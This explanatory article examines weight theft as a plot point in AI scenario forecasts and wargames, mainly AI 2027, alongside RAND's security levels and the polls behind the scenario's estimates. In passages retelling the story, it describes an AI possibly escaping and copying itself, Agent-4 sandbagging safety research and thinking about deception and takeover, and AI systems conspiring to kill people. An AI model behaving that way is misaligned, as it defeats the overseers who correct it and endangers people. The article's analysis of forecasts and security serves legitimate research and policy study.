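# Weight theft as a turning point in AI scenario forecasts and wargames

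## What stolen model weights are, and how scenarios and exercises are made

Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a trained AI model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Several published accounts of how advanced AI might develop depend on a single theft. A state, usually China, copies the leading American model, and the competition between the two countries speeds up or turns hostile. In AI 2027, a narrative published in April 2025, China steals the best model of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, early in 2027. Some strategy essays use such a theft as a premise, and players in role-play exercises about AI often attempt one.

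### What a thief gets

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a very long chain of simple calculations. Training on an enormous quantity of text adjusts the numbers in that chain until the output becomes useful. The final numbers are the model weights. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, assumed that the weight files of frontier models (the most capable of their time) run to terabytes. Producing such a file is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

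Stolen weights are closer to a finished weapon than to a weapon design, and the thief can duplicate them at will. Someone who steals a design still has to find materials, build a factory and test the result, which may take years and may fail. As the trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out in June 2024, an intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the developer may never notice. But stolen weights become outdated quickly, because the thief has only the model as it was when copied, while the developer goes on to train the next one.

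According to RAND, the thief still needs computing power to run the model and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. In practice, the thief also needs serving software and engineers who know how to tune it, because a large model runs across many chips at once.

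Even when the price per word is low, running a great many copies of a model to do research takes data centres, though answering one person's questions takes little hardware. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to rely on commercial data centres. A state short of chips may therefore find it easier to get the weights than to run them at that scale. The thief does not need the developer's consent, and the developer's usage rules and monitoring apply only to the copies on its own servers.

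### Three ways to take a model's abilities

Copying the weights is one way to acquire a model's abilities. Another is to learn the developer's algorithmic secrets, which are know-how about training and running models that can fit in a short text or in someone's memory. A third is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which transfers some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights.

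Algorithmic secrets are easy to underrate because they do not run on their own. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which calls them "insights", cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year. The report's example of a secret worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A spy who obtained it before publication would not have had a working model, but the spy's employer could have used it to improve every model it trained afterwards, if it had the chips, data and engineers to train models at all.

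Stealing weights gives a country a one-time gain in AI capability, while stealing algorithmic secrets speeds up its later progress. The distinction matters in arms race scenarios because a country that catches up by stealing weights can fall behind again within months. But if the stolen model can do AI research, as AI 2027 supposes, the weights also speed up later progress.

The three routes also require moving very different amounts of data. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, compared two terabytes a month for the weights with one kilobyte a month, roughly a long paragraph, for the most useful secrets. Dean called the difference "around a million times", but the two figures differ by a factor of about two billion. Distillation falls between them, since a million answers of 500 words each come to about three gigabytes of text, several hundred times less than the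 weight file.

RAND assumed that the large size of model weights makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Most uses of a model do not require access to the whole file, so a developer can keep it on a few guarded servers behind restricted interfaces. Algorithmic secrets cannot be confined in this way because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They can also leak in ways that network monitoring would not detect. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

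Distillation is unusual because the developer's own servers produce every answer the copier collects. The developer can see all the traffic but may be unable to tell a copier from a busy customer. In 2024, RAND listed distillation as a possible route of attack, alongside model extraction (working out a model's weights from its responses). Most of the experts it consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

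### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most writing about weight theft uses terms from the 2024 RAND report, which sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and gave each a matching security level (SL). A developer at SL3, for instance, should be able to withstand attackers up to OC3.

| Attacker class | People | Duration | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
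| OC1: amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

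The figures for OC3 describe an outside group. An insider, such as a disgruntled researcher, has far less money and expertise but starts with access. The gap between OC4 and OC5 is also wider than one might expect from the labels. RAND says the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they prioritize most. RAND also uses weaker wording for the highest security level. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

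The scale is based on expert judgement, not measurement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 attack methods, and asked how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The published scores are roughly the middle of the experts' opinions. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for states, which are the thieves in nearly every scenario. RAND also suspected its assessments were too low, since the public never hears of most advanced operations.

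The attacker classes have not changed since 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced them in July 2026 and added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for facilities that would meet SL5. Dean had already split RAND's scale for AI 2027 into a Weights Security Level (WSL) and a Secrets Security Level. A company reaches a given WSL if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal a frontier model's weights in under two months. The abbreviation can mislead because the 2026 RAND report also uses "WSL" for the original 2024 levels, which have no two-month limit.

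The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers' security at roughly SL3 in 2026. This is a commentator's estimate, not an audit. If it is right, those companies could not expect to stop a determined state from stealing their weights.

### Forecasts, scenarios, essays and exercises

The works that feature a theft are of several kinds, and they support different conclusions.

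A forecast states what its author expects, with a date or a probability, so that it can be checked against later events. Dean's supplement, for example, forecasts security levels for American and Chinese companies through December 2027 and states that many of the predictions "have high uncertainty". A forecast's value depends on the reasoning and data behind it and, once the dates have passed, on whether it was right.

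An illustrative scenario describes one possible course of events in enough detail for people to plan against it. Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell made it famous by coming through the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which recounts this history, describes such scenarios as plausible but not necessarily likely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of happening as written. A good scenario can show whether a sequence of events is coherent and, if it isn't, which step fails. Adding detail makes a scenario more useful for planning but less probable. AI 2027 is hard to classify because it is written as a scenario but comes with forecasts.

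In a strategy essay, the writer argues for a course of action and gives weight theft as a reason for it. Readers can check the facts and the logic. But the writer chose the threat and the remedy together, so a theft in the essay is not separate evidence that one will occur.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play in which people acting for states, companies or officials respond to a developing situation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who run the AI game Intelligence Rising, place it between a decision game and a full-scale wargame. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt and usually see no consequences of their answers. A full-scale wargame may last more than a week and take a year to prepare.

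The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says that a game can illustrate that an outcome is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable. Games also cannot be reproduced, because different players make different choices from the same starting point. Repeating a game with different players and starting conditions makes its conclusions more robust.

Games are good at exposing bad assumptions. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days. In the game it took 34, by which time Germany had won, and the army reworked its plans. But players can rehearse only what someone in the room has thought of. The handbook also quotes a 1950 speech by Admiral Nimitz, who said the US Navy had gamed the war with Japan so thoroughly that only the kamikaze attacks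 came as a surprise.

A game's purpose also affects what its results can show. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* separates learning games, which give players experience of making decisions, from analytic games, which collect information about the decisions players make. Much AI gaming so far leans towards learning. Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching tool, and RAND's *Day After AGI Games*, of which RAND has run hundreds, are meant to prepare policymakers and others for disruption by advanced AI. If players in such games repeatedly steal weights, that is decent evidence of what informed people think a rival would try, but much weaker evidence that the attempt would work.

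### Who decides whether a theft succeeds

Whether it works in the game is a matter of adjudication, the process that determines the outcome of players' moves. Suppose the team playing China announces that it will copy an American company's weights. The NATO handbook describes four ways to settle what happens next:

- an expert, or a group of them, considers the move and announces the result;
- the players discuss it and agree on the likely outcome, perhaps with a weighted roll of the dice;
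- a model, a simulation or a table built from past data supplies the answer; or
- fixed rules settle it, as in a board game.

These methods can give quite different results from the same move. A facilitator who thinks company security is poor will let the theft succeed, but under a table that assumes SL4 defences, the same theft may fail nine times out of ten. Intelligence Rising mixes the methods. Each team has a "cyber power" score, which the facilitator uses, along with personal judgement, to resolve moves that players describe in their own words. Teams may also keep a move secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it privately and so controls what the victim finds out.

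This gives the adjudicator a lot of influence. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player" and advises as light a touch as possible. Some games appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose only role is to adjudicate, so that players need not trust the facilitator's neutrality. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that in designing their game, running it and writing up the results, they pushed its narratives in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". The problem is more acute in a written scenario, because the author makes every move for every side and decides which moves succeed.

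### Four questions to ask of each case

Forecasts, essays and games are easier to compare if the same questions go to each:

- When does the theft happen?
- Does the victim notice, and how fast?
- Whom does the victim blame?
- What does anyone do about it?

Whether a theft is detected, who did it, and how soon it is discovered are separate questions that an author can easily confuse. A developer may find signs of copying without knowing who did it. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it, and a government may be privately certain but still lack a case it can put to allies or the public. Quick discovery matters because a thief can use the weights from the first day. RAND noted in 2024 that most intrusions by the best-resourced groups go undiscovered for years. In AI 2027, Dean expects a much faster discovery. The theft happens in early 2027,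 and the US government learns of it within a month and knows that China is responsible. It then helps the leading American company tighten its security.

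## AI 2027: how the story tells the theft and what follows

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) moves month by month from the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 to machines that outdo people at every mental task. OpenBrain's main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional stand-in for China's leading AI companies. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked in AI safety and policy; and Romeo Dean, who also wrote the security supplement. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

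### How they wrote it and what they call it

The group wrote one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next. When they reached the end, they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI governance and technical specialists. The first ending they finished was a disaster in which OpenBrain keeps racing, and they then wrote a more hopeful one in which it slows down. The theft happens in February 2027 and the endings split that October, so both include it.

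Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the scenario their best guess, give "predictive accuracy" as their goal and recommend neither ending. They were much more confident in the chapters up to the end of 2026, which mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores, than in the later ones. In the scenario, AI starts to speed up its own development in 2027, and they thought events from then on could plausibly run up to about five times faster or slower than written. The theft happens in February 2027, early in this less certain period.

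In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that adding detail makes a scenario less likely. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that roughly four out of five futures would move more slowly. In November 2025 the team added a note to *AI 2027* clarifying that, when they published, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later.

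### Steal now or wait

In early 2026, OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 to help with its research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. AI 2027 calls this an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms. Larger data centres, which account for about half of AI progress, grow at their usual speed.

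This creates a new reason to steal the weights. A year earlier, the worst OpenBrain had to fear was a leak of algorithmic secrets. Now its executives estimate that stealing Agent-1 could speed up China's research by nearly 50%. The company's defences are at SL2, and it is working towards SL3. According to a footnote, about 5% of OpenBrain's staff are on the security team, but the company mostly stops them from imposing measures that would slow research.

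The mid-2026 chapter is titled "China Wakes Up". China holds about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, much of it in older or smuggled chips, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader orders the country's AI companies to pool their research and starts filling a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant with chips. The intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights, which are harder to get than the algorithmic secrets they already pick up all the time. The cyber force thinks it can succeed with help from spies, though perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, by which time OpenBrain's security may be too strong to breach.

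Figures from elsewhere in the story show why it is tempting for China to wait for Agent-2 rather than steal Agent-1. Agent-1 adds 50% to research speed in early 2026 and 100% by January 2027, while Agent-2, its successor, adds 200%. Waiting therefore makes the gain from theft two to four times larger. If China can make only one attempt, waiting is the better choice unless it cuts the chance of success by at least half. This rough estimate leaves out the months in which China could already have been using Agent-1.

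China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for Agent-2 only because their cyber force expects a single chance. If it could count on a second, China would take Agent-1 at once and Agent-2 later. The leaders have not acted by the time Agent-2 appears, and the story does not show them reaching a decision.

### The theft

Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped from the company, and OpenBrain decides not to release it. Apart from Chinese intelligence, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials know the model's full abilities. The "legions" of Chinese spies inside the company in the main text are a joke. According to a footnote, there are several, and China has coerced many of them through their families.

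In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government. Officials care most about its ability to hack, which is slightly below that of the best humans, but thousands of copies can run at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Some officials bring up nationalizing OpenBrain, but the President adds security requirements to the company's defence contract instead.

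The new requirements come too late to prevent the theft. China's leaders recognize Agent-2's value and order their spies to steal it, and the spies copy the weights in under two hours with an insider's help. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic alerts the company's leaders to an unusual transfer, and they tell the White House. According to an explanatory box in *AI 2027*, the thieves have fooled or disabled the live monitoring, so the alarm presumably comes too late to stop the copying.

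Russia tries to steal the model at about the same time but fails, because it has waited too long and has not placed spies where it needs them. Its agents regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no major AI project that could use them.

AI 2027 deals with attribution in half a sentence, which calls the signs of a nation-state operation "unmistakable". Those signs don't show which state was responsible, and two were after the same file. The President's next action on the theft is to retaliate against China, and nobody in the story asks how the White House ruled out Russia. An author who knows the culprit can easily skip this step, but a government would have to identify the state responsible before deciding on reprisals.

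### The American and Chinese responses

The White House puts military and intelligence officers on OpenBrain's security team, and their first job is to prevent another theft. They close most of the data centres' outside connections and monitor the rest more closely. They keep some fast connections, although cutting them all would be the simplest fix, because the data centres training the next model have to exchange weights quickly and research would be delayed without them.

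The President also authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By now 40% of China's AI computing power is in the Tianwan zone, which has closed its connections to the outside world. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips are made. The immediate response combines covert action with a military signal, and the story mentions no public accusation or new sanctions at this point.

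DeepCent has to get Agent-2 running with about half of OpenBrain's computing power. Its chips are more numerous but worse on average, and they are of several kinds, which makes them hard to use together. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat this as a problem that takes effort and testing more than insight, which suits the stolen model. Besides speeding up DeepCent's research, Agent-2 helps the engineers get it running, and within a month or so they are using their chips almost as efficiently as the Americans.

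By May, officials are satisfied that the weights are secure for now. OpenBrain has a larger model, Agent-3, and has closed more of its fast connections, so repeating the February operation would take over three months. A top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed, but the intelligence agencies are confident they would detect one in advance.

They are less confident about algorithmic secrets, because OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. The government requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some who sympathize with AI safety, the last group for fear that they will leak. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, gets through and keeps sending secrets to Beijing. The clearances also push out some of the people most likely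 to object when a model misbehaves, which matters later in the plot.

### Two months behind

In August the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last spy. By then, China has learned how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. China must now train its own models. It has trained Agent-2 further but is progressing only about half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has fewer chips.

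| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2026 | 1.5 (Agent-1) | About six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3 (Agent-2) | Planning the theft |
| March 2027 | 4 (Agent-3) | Getting Agent-2 to run well |
| June 2027 | 10 (Agent-3, improved) | Using Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | 25 | Multiplier of 10, two months behind |
| September 2027 | 50 (Agent-4) | Two months behind |

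The figures are consistent, since China reaches in August the multiplier that OpenBrain had in June. But China falls further behind in ability even as the gap in time shrinks, because OpenBrain makes more progress in each month of its lead. In mid-2026, a six-month lead at a multiplier of 1.5 equals about nine months of ordinary research on algorithms. In August 2027, a two-month lead at multipliers between 10 and 25 equals 20 to 50 months.

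The right measure depends on the decision. A general who wants to know whose AI would win a cyber conflict should look at the gap in ability, which has grown in America's favour. The gap in time matters more for deciding whether OpenBrain can risk a pause, because it is roughly how long the pause could last before DeepCent caught up.

It is hard to tell from the story how much of the narrowing comes from the theft, because China also has its spies' reports on Agent-3 and has brought almost all of its usable computing power under DeepCent. The theft clearly gives China a model that can do research and is better than any it could have built itself at the time.

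The mood in Washington is as grim as during the worst part of the Cold War. The White House tightens chip export restrictions and draws up plans to hand other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain if the lead is in danger. It also asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. In Beijing, the doves suggest trying harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre, while the hawks want action against Taiwan. China is also interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

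### How the gap enters the decision to race or slow down

In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it thinks a lot about deception and AI takeover. The researchers want to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until they understand what is going on.

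The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind". They fear that pausing alone could give China the lead and control over the future. In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. Less worried researchers and executives tell the committee that DeepCent is still two months behind, and that America would lose its lead by slowing down unless it sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. By this point sabotage would probably mean military strikes, partly because February's cyberattacks failed.

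The story splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes. The two-month gap is the same in both branches, so it makes the argument for racing credible but does not decide the vote. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and to the members' own fear that Agent-4 has the wrong goals.

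In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and continues. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. In October, when the lead was slightly narrower, the reason for continuing had been that America might lose. The AI systems of both countries eventually conspire against people and kill nearly everyone in 2030.

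In the slowdown ending, the warning about the lead proves correct. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. DeepCent catches up by December, two months after the vote, but China does not gain control over the future. By then the President has used emergency powers to transfer most of the computing power of the other leading American AI companies to OpenBrain, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. AI now does all the research at both companies, so the one with more chips can do more of it. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150.

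This weakens the argument that the two-month gap seemed to support. In the story, America could withstand losing its lead for a few months because it had far more chips, and the theft of weights did not change that. The committee might not have known this in October, but in August the White House had already drawn up the plan to pool computing power.

The theft is one of several reasons the government becomes involved in OpenBrain. AI was already second on the President's list of priorities before the theft, and the October committee is a response to the leaked memo, job losses and the company's growing power. The theft itself brings soldiers and intelligence officers into the company and leads officials to think about AI mainly as something to keep from China. When the safety researchers ask for a pause eight months later, the people they ask have spent most of the year protecting a lead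 over China.

### Later revisions and the authors' own grading

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since moved their forecast dates later and then earlier again. Their *AI Futures Model*, published on 31 December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario did. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the story.

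By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

AI Futures Project has also graded its scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, and noted that the group's own estimate of the research speed-up from AI was only 17% of what it had predicted. This is a serious objection to the theft storyline because the speed-up is what makes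 the weights worth stealing.

It has since lost much of its force. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) drew on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues now all think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. In the scenario it arrives in August of that year.

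The predictions about the theft's setting have done less well:

- **China's national effort.** In August the AI Futures Project called the "China Wakes Up" chapter more of a miss. They thought they would probably have heard if China had merged its AI projects and put a heavy priority on getting chips.
- **China's distance from the lead.** The story's six months looked about right. The August update put the real gap at about seven months on an index that combines many benchmarks. A forum copy of the same post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), has about four months and a remark that the index may understate the gap.
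- **Security.** OpenBrain has reached SL3 by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve that rating, because they were not yet secure against current AI agents. The group added that the position might be better for weights alone.
- **A single leader.** OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. In February the AI Futures Project put the real lead among the top American companies at no more than two months.

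Of these misses, weaker security makes a theft easier, and having several companies close to the front gives a thief more than one target, which weakens the idea that China would get only one chance. But without a national project to pool its chips, China would get less use out of stolen weights, and DeepCent would be more exposed to American sabotage. In the story, that sabotage fails because so much of China's computing power sits in one sealed zone.

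The secret part of the mid-2026 chapter can't be graded this way. Outsiders can see whether China has merged its AI companies, but they probably wouldn't know if its leaders spent the summer of 2026 debating whether to steal a model now or wait for a better one.

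## The polls and estimates behind the theft in AI 2027

The case that China could steal Agent-2 rests largely on the security forecast Dean wrote to accompany the story. It estimates how well the leading American and Chinese companies protect their models, how good AI becomes at hacking, and how likely an AI is to take control of its own servers. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes Dean as a specialist in the production and use of AI chips. For security, he drew on RAND's 2024 report and two anonymous polls of people at AI security workshops.

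### The forecast of security levels

Each Weights Security Level (WSL) requires a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. This makes the top level stricter than SL5, for which RAND set no percentage.

A parallel scale covers algorithmic secrets. To reach a given level, a company needs a 95% chance of keeping a thief from getting more than one of the past month's ten most valuable kilobytes of know-how.

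| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Size of frontier weights (terabytes) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Copying speed the thief needs (terabytes a month) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |

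The decimal levels are Dean's own, and he does not explain what a fraction of a level means. Some of the figures are inconsistent with his definitions. At 2.5 terabytes a month, copying the eight-terabyte model of December 2026 would take more than three months. To finish within two months, a thief would need to copy four terabytes a month, which would be easier to spot. The table lists OpenBrain's secrets at level 5 in December 2027, but the text gives the expected date as 2028.

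OpenBrain starts at WSL2 because it is vulnerable to insiders. Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at a leading American company could work with the weights in December 2024. He thought Google might already be at WSL3. He expected security to improve little in 2025, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek was giving away models not far behind the best American ones. In 2026, AI begins to speed up research, so a lead is worth more, and OpenBrain restricts the fast connections out of its data centres.

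DeepCent starts near zero because leading Chinese companies publish their models. It climbs more than two levels in 2026, as the Chinese government pools the country's AI research and worries about American sabotage. After publication, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the story implies a slightly later date for DeepCent's WSL3. Dean agreed but didn't change the figures because the gap was small.

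The December 2026 column can now be roughly compared with events. AI Futures Project left security levels out of its February 2026 grading, and the doubts it raised about SL3 in August applied less clearly to weights. DeepCent's climb depends on a national effort that has not visibly happened.

Even with an accurate timeline, we could not work out how likely a theft is. A company that falls short of WSL5 has less than a 95% chance of stopping a top-priority state operation, but that chance could be 90% or 10%. The likelihood of a theft also depends on the number of attempts. A company exactly at the WSL4 pass mark would more likely than not lose its weights after 14 independent attempts by the class of attacker that WSL4 is meant to stop. A theft could be likely even against good defences, but the forecast includes no estimate of how often China would try.

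From early 2027, Dean's forecast assumes that China steals the weights and that OpenBrain moves to WSL4 in response. OpenBrain's projected security level after that point depends on the theft, so it can't be evidence that the theft would happen.

### Would a state steal the weights, and when?

The most direct evidence for a theft of some kind comes from a workshop at FAR.Labs in Berkeley on 16 November 2024. Dean reports answers from 27 of the 30 participants:

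| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion to spend, SL5 for a whole frontier project would take less than six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

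The place and date match AI Security Forum's *AI Security and Global Catastrophic Risk Workshop*, a one-day event for experienced security practitioners. The organizers wanted to introduce them to arguments about catastrophic risks from AI and put them in touch with AI safety organizations. Participants did not need to know anything about AI.

People who spend a Saturday at such an event probably worry about AI more than their colleagues do. They may also have heard the organizers' arguments before they answered. But they knew how attackers work, and many security professionals who have never thought about AI might well agree with them. Even if the 27 had been a random sample of some larger group, the share of that group who agreed could plausibly range from 59% to 89%.

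The panel for RAND's own report was better documented. It included eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND showed the panel its draft scores and asked for corrections, but it asked about feasibility, not about whether or when a state would carry out a theft.

The 78% is the share of people who thought a theft more likely than not, rather than the probability of a theft. Someone who put the chance at 55% and someone who put it at 95% would both have agreed with the statement. The statement is also much broader than the event in the story. It covers theft by any state from any American company with a frontier model, while in the story China steals the leading company's best model in February 2027.

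The poll gives almost no support for February 2027 as the date of the theft. If the chance of a theft before 2030 were 78%, spread evenly over the roughly 61 months that remained, February 2027 would get a little over 1% and the whole of 2027 about 15%. The date comes from the plot, in which Agent-2 arrives in January 2027. If AI progress is slower than in the story, the theft should happen later too.

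The poll gives more support to the AI Futures Project's looser claim that it is unlikely any leading company's security will be good enough to stop China in the near future. A large majority of the workshop's participants seem to have thought so too.

### Would the US government notice?

In January 2025, ten people took part in another poll at an online FAR.Labs forecasting session on AI security. Dean lists a 90% response rate, so there may have been only nine answers. He gives one figure for each question without saying whether it is a mean or a median. If it is a mean, a single person out of ten answering 90% instead of 10% would have moved it by eight points.

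The table shows what became of the answers. Stargate is a very large data centre project led by OpenAI.

| Question | Poll | Dean's adjustment | In the forecast or story |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a state steals frontier weights from the US in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | Up slightly | The White House hears soon after the alarm |
| If the government learns that China stole an AI with a perfect score on a set of 40 hacking problems, will it urgently raise security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | Turned into an estimate of 12 months | WSL5 in December 2027 |
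| Will Stargate, or a cluster of similar size, meet SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | Up | WSL5 for the leading US project around the end of 2027 |
| Will 200 top researchers in a US government project, chosen to avoid this, include a foreign spy or coerced person? | 51.0% | None stated | One spy remains until August 2027 |
| Will 200 researchers in a Chinese project? | 31.7% | Rate of compromise set slightly lower than for the US | The last spy is gone in May 2027 |

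Dean raised the first figure because the government pays closer attention to AI in the scenario. The participants had thought it slightly less likely than not that the government would find out, but he concluded that it would do so within four weeks. In the story, it finds out even sooner.

On the unadjusted figure, there is a 53% chance that the government still doesn't know about the theft after a month, which makes that outcome about as likely as the one in AI 2027. A story can reasonably pick either, but the rest of the plot depends on the choice. If the government didn't know, the President would have no reason to order reprisals in February or to put soldiers on OpenBrain's security team, and China could go back for Agent-3.

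Dean's adjusted figure is his estimate of how likely discovery would be in a world like the one in the story, with faster AI progress and a more watchful government. That's a reasonable question, but because he adjusted the figure to fit the scenario, it doesn't give us more reason to expect the scenario itself.

None of the published questions covers how the government would work out who stole the weights. The question about raising security to SL5 starts when the government already knows that China did.

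A quiet theft would also be hard to rule out in the real world. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecaster who had worked on the scenario's timelines, called China's part "noticeably absent" a year after the scenario was published. The forecaster took this as a reason to expect a smaller role for China. The absence is fair evidence about a national effort, since merging companies and building a vast data centre are hard to hide, but it is weak evidence about espionage, because an undetected theft would have left the same public record.

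### How quickly could OpenBrain reach SL5?

The estimate of 12 months is a defensible reading of the poll. If the chance of finishing were the same every month, and there were a 32.8% chance of reaching SL5 within six months, the chance would pass 50% after about ten and a half months. But large building projects are very unlikely to finish in the early months, whatever the budget, and most of the November participants rejected six months even for an effort costing more than $100 billion.

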